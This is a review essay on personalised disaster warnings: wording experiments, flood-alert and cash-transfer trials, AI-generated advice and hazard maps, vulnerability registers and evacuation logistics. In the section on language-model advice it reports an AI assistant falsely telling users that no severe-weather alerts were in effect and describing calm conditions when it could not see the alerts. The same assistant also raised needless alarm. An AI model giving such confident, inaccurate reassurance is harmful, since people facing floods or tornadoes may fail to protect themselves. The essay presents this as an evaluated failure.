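A household-level forecast will often tell people that something terrible could happen to them but probably won't. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) tested how people in Britain react to this kind of message. The public usually sees only the colour of a Met Office amber warning, which can mean either that moderate impacts are likely or that severe impacts are possible but unlikely.

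In an online experiment with 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber, some participants saw only the colour of imaginary wind warnings. Others also read how likely and how severe the impacts were, and some of these saw the Met Office's chart combining the two. The extra information made the warnings more specific about probability and impact, but not about place.

Among people who received the extra information, red warnings produced the strongest response, followed by amber warnings of likely, moderate impacts. Amber warnings of unlikely but severe impacts produced the weakest response on every measure, including concern, trust and the intention to take protective action. People also rated these impacts as less severe than the moderate ones, although they were described as more severe.

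Responding less may be reasonable for a burdensome precaution, such as cancelling a trip, but not for one as easy as checking for updates. The loss of trust is more worrying, because a forecast that an event is unlikely can be correct. Some participants may have taken "trust" to mean confidence that the storm would come, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues also consider.

*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which, unlike those above, the forecast itself was more detailed. They compared the usual tornado polygon with five formats that showed how the probability of a tornado varied from place to place. People who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, though colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

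People who saw probabilities did not make better decisions overall. When the edge of the polygon marked a 10% chance, they made more correct decisions about sheltering where the probability was high, but fewer where it was low. One plausible reason is that forecasters who draw a polygon at a sensible threshold have already made the decision for readers, who must choose their own threshold when given a probability. If so, a household-level advisory should give a clear recommendation along with the probability.

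### Checking a warning before acting on it

People who receive a warning often look for confirmation before they act. They search online, turn on the news, look out of the window or ask a neighbour. Researchers call this milling, and it uses up lead time.

*Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings* (Smith, Grant and Thomas, 2022) describes workshops that tried out simulated emergency alerts on 80 students and staff at the University of Hull. The workshops took place in November 2019, when Britain was considering cell broadcast, which sends a loud message to every phone near chosen masts. Participants held phones that played a flood warning, then wrote down their reactions and discussed what they would do. Of the actions they mentioned, 92% were preparing to evacuate, judging whether the message was genuine and how serious the risk was, contacting other people, or clicking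 the link. One participant would have searched online, then called friends and family to see whether they had heard about the warning. A few refused to click the link because they feared a scam.

Each of the three workshops used a different message about how certain, severe and urgent the flood was. The actions people expected to take did not differ significantly between workshops. This is weak evidence that the message doesn't matter, because each workshop had fewer than 35 people and the researchers assigned participants by availability instead of at random. Personal experience seemed to matter more, though only about 15 participants had been through a flood before. Of those, 87% said they would prepare to evacuate, compared with 35% of all participants.

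The workshops are more useful for showing what people want. When Smith and colleagues asked what was missing from the message, half of the responses were requests for more specific information. For describing the location, links to maps were the most popular suggestion (30% of responses), followed by postcodes and more precise details (14% each) and the distance from the hazard (12%). But the workshops did not test whether a map would have made anyone leave sooner, and stopping to study one could delay people.

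Fear may lead people to look for more information as well as to act. In *A Walk in the Park?*, Tomczyk, Rahn and colleagues (2021) took 276 people in Germany on a simulated tour of Berlin with an imitation tourist app. Some received a thunderstorm warning through the app, and some then experienced a simulated storm. Those who had both became the most anxious, and more anxious people said they were more likely to look for further information. If a real storm has the same effect, the fear that Weyrich and colleagues say makes people act could also delay them by making them look for information first.

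In the hurricane experiment, participants who clicked for more details or spent longer on the page identified the main hazard less often. Mol and colleagues think this is because people who were already unsure searched for longer, not because the extra details confused them.

Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, can be sensible. When Los Angeles County accidentally sent an evacuation warning to nearly 10 million people, those who checked first were right to do so. Officials should aim to make checking quick, for example by naming the place and the source in the message and putting the same information on an official website. Asking neighbours may become less useful as advice becomes more specific. If one household is advised to hire a flood barrier and the household next door is not, each could conclude that its own advice is wrong, unless both messages explain that the advice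 depends on floor height.

### Advice from a language model

Language models can write a separate message for every recipient, in many languages, at little cost. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) presents Climate RADAR, a system that uses a language model to turn disaster data into recommendations for residents, volunteers and city staff. Automatic checks compare each message with the data and safety rules, and the system passes doubtful cases to a person.

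The recommendations start from a risk index:

Rᵢ,ₜ = αHᵢ,ₜ + βEᵢ,ₜ + γVᵢ,ₜ + δSᵢ,ₜ

Here i is a region and t is a time. H is the hazard, E is exposure, V is vulnerability and S stands for signals about social behaviour. The weights α, β, γ and δ can differ between floods, heatwaves and other hazards, and a statistical model estimates them using records of past disasters.

The index has one value for a whole region, so numbers 12 and 14 would receive the same score, however personal the advice.

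Adding the four parts also lets a region score highly without facing any hazard. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is 0.25. A hilltop district with no flood hazard but 0.9 for everything else gets 0.675, while a riverside district with the maximum flood hazard and 0.5 for everything else gets 0.625. Different weights could make such cases rarer, but multiplying by the hazard would prevent them, because any region with no hazard would score zero.

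Lim reports that the share of people who took the recommended protective action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and that average response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7. If Climate RADAR caused these changes, its effect was far larger than any found in the other experiments described here. The figures come from a study of 52 people combined with a pilot in one city, and the design does not rule out several other explanations.

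Lim doesn't make clear which alternative Climate RADAR outperformed. In one place it is a short text alert reading "Flood risk in your area", and in another it is a set of technical dashboards. The time allowed for acting is also given as both 20 minutes and 15 minutes. Lim doesn't explain how participants came to use one system or the other, or how much of the result comes from the pilot, where the people using each system may have differed in other ways.

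The numbers are also hard to reconcile with 52 people. Neither 41.9% nor 79.4% of 52 is a whole number. If 26 people had used each system and made one decision each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points either way. Lim gives a range of 28.2 to 44.1 points, which is only about 8 points either way, so the analysis must include many decisions by each person or data from the pilot. Repeated decisions by the same person are not independent, and if the analysis treated them as independent, the true uncertainty is larger than Lim reports.

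Even a well-run comparison with "Flood risk in your area" would provide little evidence about AI, because that message contains no instructions. A human-written message with the same instructions as the AI message might have worked just as well. Clear instructions plausibly help, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the risk index or the personal wording.

The study's explanation of why some participants hesitated is more believable. Older people and recent migrants struggled with unfamiliar terms, couldn't work out where the shelters were, and relied on confirmation from people they knew. According to Lim, simpler words and pictograms raised the share of older people who acted within 15 minutes from 63% to 71%, and step-by-step directions to a shelter raised it to 75%. These groups must have been small, so the percentages are uncertain, but directions to a shelter are specific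 advice that is obviously useful.

Fluent advice can also discourage people from acting. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The idea came from an incident during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when a version of the assistant without access to official alerts told its user that no alerts were in effect.

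To measure how common such mistakes are, Fadurudeen recorded real National Weather Service alerts in October 2026 and replayed 69 cases. The assistant gave false reassurance in 26 of them (37.7%) without the alerts and in none with them. It typically did this by describing calm conditions or saying that there was no immediate threat. When it was instead told to admit that it couldn't see alerts, it did so in only 12 cases and gave false reassurance in 31.

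Even with access to alerts, an assistant given only basic instructions raised some needless alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was active. With the full instructions, which included a sentence telling it not to invent urgency, it raised none.

Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to classify its answers. In the first round of classification, the complete system's rate of false reassurance was 9.1%, and it fell to zero only after the categories were changed. These weaknesses don't easily explain a difference as large as 26 cases versus none. A more serious problem is that the computer collecting the alerts was in sleep mode 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings for tornadoes and flash floods, when a falsely reassuring answer could do the most harm. The study also didn't measure how people reacted to the answers. A more capable model might be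 better at indicating when it lacks information, but it would still need the official alerts.

### Redrawing the map

AI can also make existing hazard information easier to use. In Japan, more than 1,700 municipalities produce their own hazard maps, often without a professional mapmaker. These maps tend to be cluttered, with too many roads, labels and similar colours.

In *Agentic Hazard Mapper*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses several language models to redesign an official hazard map. One selects which features to keep, another selects colours and symbols, and a third arranges the legend. Ordinary mapping software then draws the map, and further models check it for faults and specify changes. Fixed rules prevent the models from altering the hazard zones or their categories. The system therefore changes only how the risk information is presented, and that information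 is no finer than on the official map.

The researchers tested the maps on 24 people aged 21 to 31 who lived in Japan. Each person used an official map for one part of a city and a redesigned map for another. They had to find shelters, judge the risks at an imaginary home and plan an evacuation route. With the redesigned maps they scored 75% on average, against 66% with the official ones, and finished in 19.9 minutes instead of 26.5. Twenty of the 24 preferred the redesigned maps, but participants didn't feel more confident in their answers when using them.

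This is fairly good evidence that a clearer map helps people find information, because each person used both kinds and the researchers varied the order. A professional mapmaker might have done as well or better, so it doesn't show that the design has to come from AI. The tasks also matched the aims the researchers had given the system, which may have favoured its maps. For a town that can't afford a mapmaker, though, the fair comparison is with the map it has now.

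The maps are for planning ahead, and nobody in the study was facing an approaching flood. Before the test, 21 of the 24 participants said they rarely or never used hazard maps, so the benefit depends on getting people to look at one. Simplifying a map can also remove detail that a household needs. Some participants found small creeks and local roads harder to make out on the redesigned maps, which would matter most to a family living beside one of those creeks.

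## Do warnings that reach households reduce losses?

Most of the experiments on wording and maps measured what people clicked, understood or intended. To learn whether warnings reduce losses, researchers have to follow people through real floods. The largest trial of this kind is in Bihar, India, where Google forecasts river floods and sends alerts to Android phones. Few people there could receive them. A 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages found that only about one respondent in five used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of policies against poverty.)

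### Volunteers with loudspeakers in Bihar

Jagnani and Pande registered a trial, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (2019), covering 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. In all of them, Android users with location services switched on get Google's alert. In 160 panchayats, chosen at random, trained volunteers also pass it on through loudspeakers, phone calls, text messages and home visits. The other 159 have no active volunteers. In an earlier pilot, Jagnani and Pande had relied on council heads, who received alerts by WhatsApp and text message.

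The results so far come from IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025). IDinsight, a research firm, interviewed 5,582 households after the 2023 floods, about 79% of the sample. The table compares households in panchayats with and without volunteers.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 (294% more) | 3.52 (503% more) |
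| Received any alert | 26% more likely | 71% more likely |
| Received an alert before the water came | 45% more likely | 83% more likely |
| Said they trusted the alerts completely | 56% more likely | 91% more likely |

These figures imply that the average household without volunteers received about 0.7 alerts in 2023, and the average household with them about 4.2. The volunteers clearly made a large difference to who heard the warning, but it's less clear how many households they still missed, because IDinsight gives only relative increases. If 20% of households without volunteers received an alert, for example, "71% more likely" would mean 34% with them. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, since households that never received an alert had little reason to say they trusted the alerts.

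There is less evidence that people acted on the warnings. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households without them. It gives no figure for all households, and an effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample.

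According to IDinsight, households with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees (35.51%) less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees (8.92%) less on treating injuries. Both percentages imply the same average for households without volunteers, about 19,400 rupees. Households are unlikely to spend equal amounts on illness and injury, so both percentages are probably shares of total medical spending. In that case, total medical spending was about 44% lower in households with volunteers, and their spending on illness was more than 35.5% below the illness spending of other households.

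That would be a very large effect for a warning, and IDinsight gives no margin of error. Moving to dry ground earlier could plausibly prevent some illness, but the volunteers were also trained in community outreach, so some of the benefit may have come from their help or advice during the flood rather than from the forecast. The reported saving of $12 to $36 in medical costs per dollar spent applies to a season of severe flooding, and the programme also costs money in mild years.

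Among the households that suffered the worst flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, enough to move a household from the median to about the 56th percentile. They were also less likely to draw on savings, mortgage property or take out loans. Again, this is a result for a subgroup, and the index doesn't measure how many animals or harvests people saved. After the 2019 monsoon, 65% of households that Jagnani and Pande surveyed had a smaller harvest, 31% had damage to their house and 25% had lost livestock. Their first results, published in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, left open whether people lost fewer assets and whether more lives were saved.

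IDinsight calls the findings "early results". In September 2025, the trial's registration still listed it as ongoing, with an end date of July 2026, and no final paper seems to have appeared by late 2026. Until one does, the increase in alerts is best treated as well established and the fall in medical spending as promising.

The trial tests the delivery of alerts. Even a final paper could not show whether finer forecasts help, because the same forecast covers both groups of panchayats. To test finer forecasts, researchers would have to send alerts to volunteers in every panchayat, basing some on a forecast for the village and others on a forecast for the district.

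### Money within days of a flood

Several aid agencies now send money along with warnings. In this approach, called anticipatory action, they agree in advance who will be paid and which forecast will trigger the payment. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, tested it in randomised trials with the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP). Every village received a flood warning, and the payments to villages within each country differed only in their date.

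| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Share of a month's minimum food spending | 80% | 39% |
| Early payments began | 2 days after the flood peak | 2 days before the flood peak |
| Later payments | about 6 weeks after the peak | about 1 month after the peak |

The first survey took place when only the early group had received its money. Across both countries, this group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of how varied and nutritious their diets were, and relied about 7% less on ways of coping such as skipping meals. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.1 standard deviations lower, and life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. In Bangladesh, the early group had also borrowed 17% less and saved 37% more, though the extra savings came to only $3.

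Once the second group had also been paid, Christian and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in diet or mental health. They conclude that paying early is a pure gain, because early recipients were better off at first and no worse off later. The lack of difference could also mean that the early money had run out and the later money had done little. The researchers could check this in Bangladesh, where a third group of villages had to wait two months for payment. About six weeks after the early payment, recipients still had better diets than people who had received nothing.

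This is good evidence for paying quickly, but the gains are modest, and some may have come earlier without adding to the total. In Nepal, the early group spent about $11 less on house repairs in the second survey, perhaps because it had already made them. "No significant difference" is also consistent with a small advantage to the later group. A summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) says that the early gains "did not fade over time", which is true of the six weeks in Bangladesh but overstates the results of the last surveys. In those, the only clear difference in food or mental health was that early recipients in Bangladesh relied 4% less on measures such as skipping meals.

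The trials provide little evidence that early payments prevent damage. Christian and colleagues found no effect on assets in either Nepal or Bangladesh. In Nepal the money arrived after the flood peaked, too late to pay for moving animals or raising a floor. Its effect on diet was still clearer there than in Bangladesh, though the payment was also nearly three times as large. The money seems to have helped people get through the flood rather than reduce the damage.

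They also didn't test targeting, because they chose all recipients before the flood, including those who would be paid later. In ordinary relief, an agency first checks who was flooded, which takes months but avoids paying people who stayed dry. An agency that pays based on a forecast gives up that check, so the quality of the forecast matters more.

### Two studies of the 2020 floods

Money that arrives earlier may do more to prevent damage. In July 2020, WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The money arrived an average of seven days before the flood peaked in their village. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,803 of these households with 2,235 households on the same lists that received nothing because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-money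 company WFP used.

Households in the paid group were more likely to evacuate people and livestock and to buy food in advance, and they lost fewer assets. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults' life satisfaction was 18.7% higher. In a later survey, paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. An earlier version, *The Importance of Being Early* (2024), put that figure at 52%, so the estimate depends noticeably on the analysis.

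The study wasn't a randomised trial, and people with a working bKash account may differ from their neighbours. For instance, the paid group was slightly better educated, and 14% of it had received hygiene kits from another agency, compared with 7% of the unpaid group. Pople and colleagues adjusted for such differences where they could, but they had no data on income or wealth before the flood.

They also can't fully separate the effect of the cash from the effect of a warning. Only 60% of unpaid households said they had received a warning, and only 53% did anything to prepare. WFP didn't tell people that a flood was coming when it phoned to check their accounts. But an unexpected payment from an aid agency in the monsoon season could suggest a flood, so some recipients may have acted because of that hint rather than because they had more money to spend.

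A smaller study of the same floods avoids this problem. The Bangladesh Red Crescent paid the same amount to 3,789 households about two weeks before the peak, and later compared 222 of them with 222 similar households that hadn't been paid. Nearly everyone in both groups had received a warning. According to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods*, 27% of the paid households evacuated adults, compared with 11% of the unpaid households. The paid households lost 9% of their cattle, compared with 22% for the unpaid, and 51% had work equipment damaged or lost, compared with 72%.

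The evacuation result suggests that money helps people who already know about the flood. The property results are harder to explain, because the paid households were no more likely to have taken steps to protect their belongings. They may have protected them more effectively, or their homes may have flooded less. Unexpectedly, more of them also reported being unable to work after the flood (97% against 86%). The interviews took place nearly six months after the flood, so faulty memories could explain some of these results.

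### Village-level payments in Nigeria and Mozambique

In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly tried to decide village by village whom to pay ahead of floods in Kogi State, Nigeria, where flooding turns many communities into islands. Engineers converted Google's river forecasts into maps of where the water would spread, and a community qualified for payment when the forecast showed 20% of its land under water. Residents reported water levels and helped to adjust the triggers. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) says that this approach let the charity target areas up to ten times smaller than most such programmes do.

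GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people $105 each between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people had to wait for identity checks and were paid three days after the peak, although the article's summary lists all 4,600 as paid before the peak. Recipients described building bamboo rafts for their food and belongings and moving children and older people to higher ground.

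All 53 communities flooded, which shows that GiveDirectly picked a dangerous area. But a single forecast covering all the communities would have selected the same people, so the village-level trigger may have improved the timing but nothing else.

The share of recipients facing food shortages reportedly fell from 97% to 7%, and weekly income more than doubled, from 4,500 to 10,000 naira. But these are before-and-after figures for recipients, with no comparison group, and some recovery is likely once floodwater recedes. Recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood. Their median income had been about $3 a week, so the two payments together were worth around two years' income and would have helped a very poor family whenever they arrived.

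Reaching the right people required registration, phone calls and in-person checks as well as a forecast. About 38,000 people registered by phone, and 18,000 of them said they lived in the eligible wards. Staff phoned those 18,000, then made in-person checks on the people they had verified and on 3,000 they couldn't reach. Some people had left their phones elsewhere to charge, and others had to climb trees or rooftops to get a signal. An older survey found that about 85% of rural people in Kogi owned or could use a mobile phone, and GiveDirectly acknowledges that the rest are probably among the poorest.

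In Mozambique, the forecast itself was wrong. As Cyclone Freddy approached in March 2023, GiveDirectly sent $225 to each of 4,183 people in 11 villages because the forecast showed the river there reaching dangerous levels. Those villages didn't flood severely, but some nearby ones flooded. Staff could also see that the worst of the storm would strike much further north, but they couldn't pay anyone there because they had registered nobody. A more accurate village forecast would have helped with choosing among nearby villages, but not with the lack of registration further north.

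The mistake cost about $940,000 in payments, but it is much less wasteful than most false alarms. Nine in ten recipients had been through a significant flood in the previous year. Poor families can use the money even if the river stays low, whereas an hour in a tornado shelter is wasted if no tornado comes.

### The trial planned for Bangladesh

A larger GiveDirectly trial could separate the effect of the warning from that of the money. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes a plan for 2026 covering more than 100,000 families in and around Gaibandha, on the Jamuna. One group would get about $85 before a flood, a second would get it afterwards, a third would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing. The programme would act in a village when Google's forecast showed more than half of it flooding, and would pass on the warning about four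 days ahead.

This design would answer three questions that the other studies leave open. Comparing the warning-only group with the group that gets nothing would show the effect of the warning by itself. Comparing early cash with the warning alone would show what the money adds, and comparing early with late cash would show how much the timing of the cash matters.

The trial may turn out to be less ambitious. *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning*, from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Dhaka, describes a study in the same river basin with GiveDirectly and the University of Oxford. That study has 8,000 households in only three groups: 2,000 get a warning alone, 4,000 get a warning and early cash, and 2,000 get a warning and late cash. If this is the same trial, it can't measure the effect of the warning, because every household gets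 one. But it varies how the team selects the recipients of early cash, so it could show whether more precise targeting works better.

BIGD still lists its findings as forthcoming, and neither version seems to have produced public results by late 2026. A separate government and World Bank scheme will reduce the measured benefit of GiveDirectly's money if it pays families in the trial's comparison groups. That scheme covers 100,229 households in Gaibandha and two other districts for the 2026 season, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*.

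### Warned, with nowhere to go

Cyclone Freddy also hit Malawi, where it killed 676 people. Researchers later surveyed 378 households in Makhuwira, a flood-prone area of 63 square kilometres. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *From warning to action* (2026), a summary of research the center funded, reports that 78.6% had received a warning, but only 40% took any early action and 30.7% evacuated before the flood. This means that about half of the warned households, if not more, took no early action.

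Many people couldn't afford transport to the area's only evacuation centre. Others feared they would have no food there and stayed at home, where they could keep earning. Some households built cheap barriers of sandbags and stones, but the researcher, Charles Chunga, said these had minimal effect against such a severe flood.

In Kolwa East, a ward beside Lake Victoria in Kenya, official messages tell people to move to higher ground, but the whole ward is flat. They also direct people to an evacuation centre that doesn't exist. Residents shelter in schools and churches, but the schools aren't available in term time. Local custom forbids in-laws to share living space, which keeps some families away from crowded shelters. People who can't see or read may have to wait for a neighbour to come home and read them the text message.

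Heat presents a different obstacle, because avoiding it can cost a day's pay. In poor neighbourhoods of Lagos and Akure in Nigeria, outdoor workers told researchers that they went out in dangerous heat because they needed the income. The researchers then sent daily heat alerts to 326 residents for 39 days. Participants described drinking more water, dressing differently and changing when they did things. The alerts therefore helped with steps that cost little, although the volunteers may have been more interested than their neighbours.

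These studies found failures of information as well as a lack of capacity, although GDPC concludes from them that people lack capacity rather than comprehension. In Malawi, the message warned of prolonged rain, and many people did not take it as a flood warning. Forecasters had predicted the flood eight days ahead, but many households heard only the day before, after the warning had passed through several layers of officials. A clear message a week earlier might have let some families walk to safety without needing to pay for transport. In the Nigerian survey, residents ranked understanding the information as the biggest barrier to using it.

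### When would a finer forecast help?

Asking people what they would do if they were certain their home would flood in four days is a practical way to find out what is missing. Idris Mollah, who farms on an island in the Jamuna, more or less answered this question for Rest of World. With money, he would store food and strengthen his house for his family and his cow. With only a forecast, he would talk to his family and neighbours and "do what I can". A more precise forecast would help him much less than the $85.

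A finer forecast would help more where people have affordable options but don't know when or where to use them. Kolwa East can flood on a dry day, when rain in distant highlands raises the lake and pushes water back into the ward. A forecast of local rain would miss this, but people could use a forecast of the ward's water level to decide when to move their belongings. In the 2020 floods, the Jamuna was forecast to peak on 17 July at the gauge that triggered WFP's payments, but village peaks ranged from mid-July to early August. A family deciding whether to harvest early needs a forecast date for its own fields.

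A finer forecast or a small payment won't be enough for people to evacuate if there is no shelter, boat or passable road. A household can't build an evacuation centre with $85, so the government or an aid agency has to provide one, open it before the flood and stock it with food.

Aid agencies may therefore have more use for fine forecasts than the poorest households do. In the invented district of 1,000 households, the 100 on low ground each have a 70% chance of flooding, and a precaution that costs 20 prevents a loss of 100. Suppose none of the 100 can afford it. Telling them that their risk is 70% instead of 10% doesn't reduce their losses, which total 7,000 on average. An agency that knows who they are can give each of them 20, or 2,000 in total, and they can all protect themselves. If the agency knows only the district's average risk and divides the same 2,000 among everyone, each household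 gets 2, which is too little to pay for the precaution.

Agencies face this choice because warnings are much cheaper to provide than money. When flash floods threatened north-eastern Bangladesh in April 2026, WFP sent warnings to 315,000 people and supported 122,290 with cash, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation*. No completed trial compares payments based on a fine forecast with payments based on a coarse one, so the size of the benefit of the finer forecast is unknown.

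Being ready to pay the right households also costs money, even in years without a disaster. The International Rescue Committee spent six months registering 1,300 households in Turkana, Kenya, and watching forecasts for a drought or flood that would trigger payments. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that no forecast triggered payments and that the preparations cost about $112,000, or $86 per household. GiveDirectly plans to pay each family in Bangladesh roughly the same amount.

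## What new risks does household-level advice bring?

Advising a household, unlike warning a county, requires somebody to find out who uses a wheelchair, who depends on an oxygen machine and who has no car, and to store those facts with an address. Neighbours may also receive different instructions, which affects whether people believe the instructions and how many cars end up on the same road.

### Registers of people who need help

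*AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) describes apps that use people's profiles to tailor emergency advice. Governments have more experience of collecting such facts, through registers of vulnerable residents. In the Australian state of Victoria, a public inquiry into the 2009 bushfires recommended that councils list residents who need individual advice to evacuate, and give the list to the police. Registers now cover 64 council areas. To qualify, people must be frail or impaired, be unable to understand or respond to a warning, have nobody to help them, and consent. *Guidance to Support the Management of Vulnerable Persons Registers*, from Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, lists what a record can include, such as a home ventilator, dialysis, dementia, drug use and dangerous animals. The details that help police bring the right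 equipment could also help a burglar find a frail person with no one nearby.

Getting consent to list people on a register is difficult, because some people who can't understand a warning can't understand a consent form either, though a representative may agree for them. When Victoria evaluated its vulnerable persons registers in 2019, only half of the records had a consent form attached. A missing form doesn't prove that nobody asked, but the *Vulnerable Persons Registers Evaluation* (2020) by the state's Department of Health and Human Services reports that some people hadn't agreed or hadn't realised they were being listed, and later asked to be removed. Some councils also kept informal lists that included people who had refused.

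The loss of privacy is easier to justify if the register helps people to escape. It did in December 2015, when officials expected a fire near Wye River to force an evacuation three or four days later. They used the register to contact people before Christmas, found them somewhere to stay, and gave them top priority in the evacuation on Christmas Day. But in a fast grass fire, the police often have no time to consult the register. Excluding training, they generated 383 evacuation reports from the registers in 2014 and 60 in 2018, though the number of emergencies also varies from year to year. The evaluation's survey findings are less certain than these counts, because only 19 of the 64 councils replied.

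A register can also make people feel safer than they are. Some people on Victoria's registers, and their families, believed being listed guaranteed help. When Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017, officials contacted fewer than 5% of the people on the state's register, according to research cited in KFF Health News' *Los Angeles Weighs a Disaster Registry. Disability Advocates Warn Against False Assurances*. California's emergency office "strongly discourages" registers, partly because they may deter people from making their own plans. Los Angeles County dropped an earlier register but decided to study the idea again after the Eaton Fire. At least a third of those who died in Altadena had impairments that could have affected their escape, and their median age was 77, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After botched fire evacuations, L.A. County considers disaster registry for elderly, disabled*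 (2025).

Victoria now requires evidence of consent, records every use of the register, and has agencies check each entry twice a year. Independent oversight could also help. Citizens Advice's *Ask Once* proposes a "Data Ombudsman". It found that 70% of British consumers supported a single register shared by energy, water and telecoms companies, but 43% had concerns about how companies use their data.

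These safeguards protect people's data but don't help them evacuate. A personal evacuation plan, agreed in advance with people who can help, is more useful than a name on a list. Since 2021, Japan has required municipalities to try to prepare such plans. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *A Government Program Promoting the Creation of Individual Evacuation Plans*, suggests starting with people who live in flood or landslide areas, are in poor health or live alone. But The Japan Times' *Evacuation plans for people in need* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of municipalities had finished their plans by March 2024. In Victoria, only 150 of the 2,869 people removed from the registers were removed because they had a plan.

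For people who need advice but not rescue, an app could work without a central list. It could send every phone the same local forecast, which the phone would combine with household details that never leave the device. Geofenced alerts already use location this way. People without smartphones would still need another way to get advice.

### Insurers and lenders

An estimate of one home's risk is also useful to the company that insures it. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed wildfire app. The app would combine photos of a home's exterior with satellite, weather and other data to produce a risk score (such as 72 out of 100, give or take 10) and recommendations such as trimming shrubs. No working model existed, so participants saw only mock-up screens. Seven discussed the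 idea in an online town hall in December 2025, and the other 23 watched a recording before answering the survey.

Twenty of the 30 participants said they would be likely to use the app. Of the 28 who answered a question about concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, 12 chose accuracy or uncertainty, and 11 chose the use of their photos. Cost was the most common barrier to acting on the advice, chosen by 19 of 29. Twenty-two would share their result with family and 17 with neighbours, but seven with an insurer. One participant feared the app might sell the information to insurance companies. Another hoped to use it to keep the house in a condition insurers like and so avoid losing cover.

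The researchers recruited volunteers, none of whom lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, where the 2025 fires did some of their worst damage. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the county as a whole. Participants also rated the app as fair to different neighbourhoods, but nobody can judge that before a model exists. The study is more useful for identifying the conflict over insurance, though it doesn't show what insurers would do with the scores.

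Hosseini and colleagues recommend keeping the app separate from insurers unless residents choose to share their results. Even then, residents who keep their results private may end up paying more for insurance. Suppose the storm that threatens the invented district of 1,000 households comes once in ten years on average, and a flooded house costs 100,000 to repair. An insurer that knows only the district's average risk has to charge every household 1,000 a year, before expenses. With household estimates, it would charge 7,000 by the river and about 333 higher up. If sharing is voluntary, the households higher up will share their results to get the lower price. The insurer can then infer that the rest are by the river and charge them 7,000 without seeing their data.

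There are good arguments for insurance prices that reflect risk, because they reward an owner who raises the floor and discourage building beside the river. But a family that bought its house years ago may be unable to pay or move, and if the risk estimate is wrong, as estimates for single properties often may be, it could pay an extra 6,667 a year for a danger that doesn't exist. Mortgage lenders also have an interest in the estimate, because the house secures the loan, and could refuse to lend on a home that is expensive to insure. Consent alone can't prevent this. Lawmakers would have to decide whether insurers and lenders may use data collected for safety advice, and give owners a way to see and correct it.

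### When the house next door gets different advice

Numbers 12 and 14, the neighbours with different floor heights, could receive opposite advice that is correct for each house. No study seems to have tested how neighbours react to this, but some doubt would be rational. Suppose a service independently gives each household a 10% chance of wrong advice, and only 5% of neighbouring pairs need different advice. A family that hears the same advice as next door can be 98% sure that its own is right. If the advice differs, the family can be only 59% sure, because the mismatch is more likely to come from an error in one of the messages than from a real difference between the houses.

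If 30% of neighbouring pairs really need different advice, a family that hears something different from next door can still be 82% sure that its own advice is right. Explaining the difference also helps families trust their advice, especially if both can check the reason, as they can with the steps leading up to number 14. Reasons that involve illness are harder to share. If number 14 gets an early message because a resident uses an oxygen machine, the service can't explain the difference to number 12 without disclosing his condition.

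Differences in official wording can cause confusion. After a typhoon in 2019, Japan's government found that people had struggled to distinguish an evacuation "advisory" from an evacuation "order". According to Japan's Cabinet Office, people evacuated late, and many older and disabled people were among those badly affected. Residents could at least discuss those terms, because they were public. Private advice to each household could vary in many more ways.

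### One road out

Advice that is right for each household separately can be dangerous when everyone follows it. Suppose that leaving costs each household in the invented district 2 and prevents a loss of 100. The households by the river have a 70% risk of that loss and the others 3.3%, so leaving is worthwhile for all 1,000. But the only road out carries 300 cars an hour, and the river will cut it off in two hours, so at one car per household, only 600 households can get away.

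If households join the queue in random order, about 40 of the 100 riverside households will not have got out when the road floods. About 40 of the 400 households left behind will have their homes flooded, and some of those people may be in their cars, which can be more dangerous than being at home. If the riverside households go first, they are all out in 20 minutes, and 500 others can follow before the road floods. The 400 households that remain are all on higher ground, and about 13 of them will have their homes flooded.

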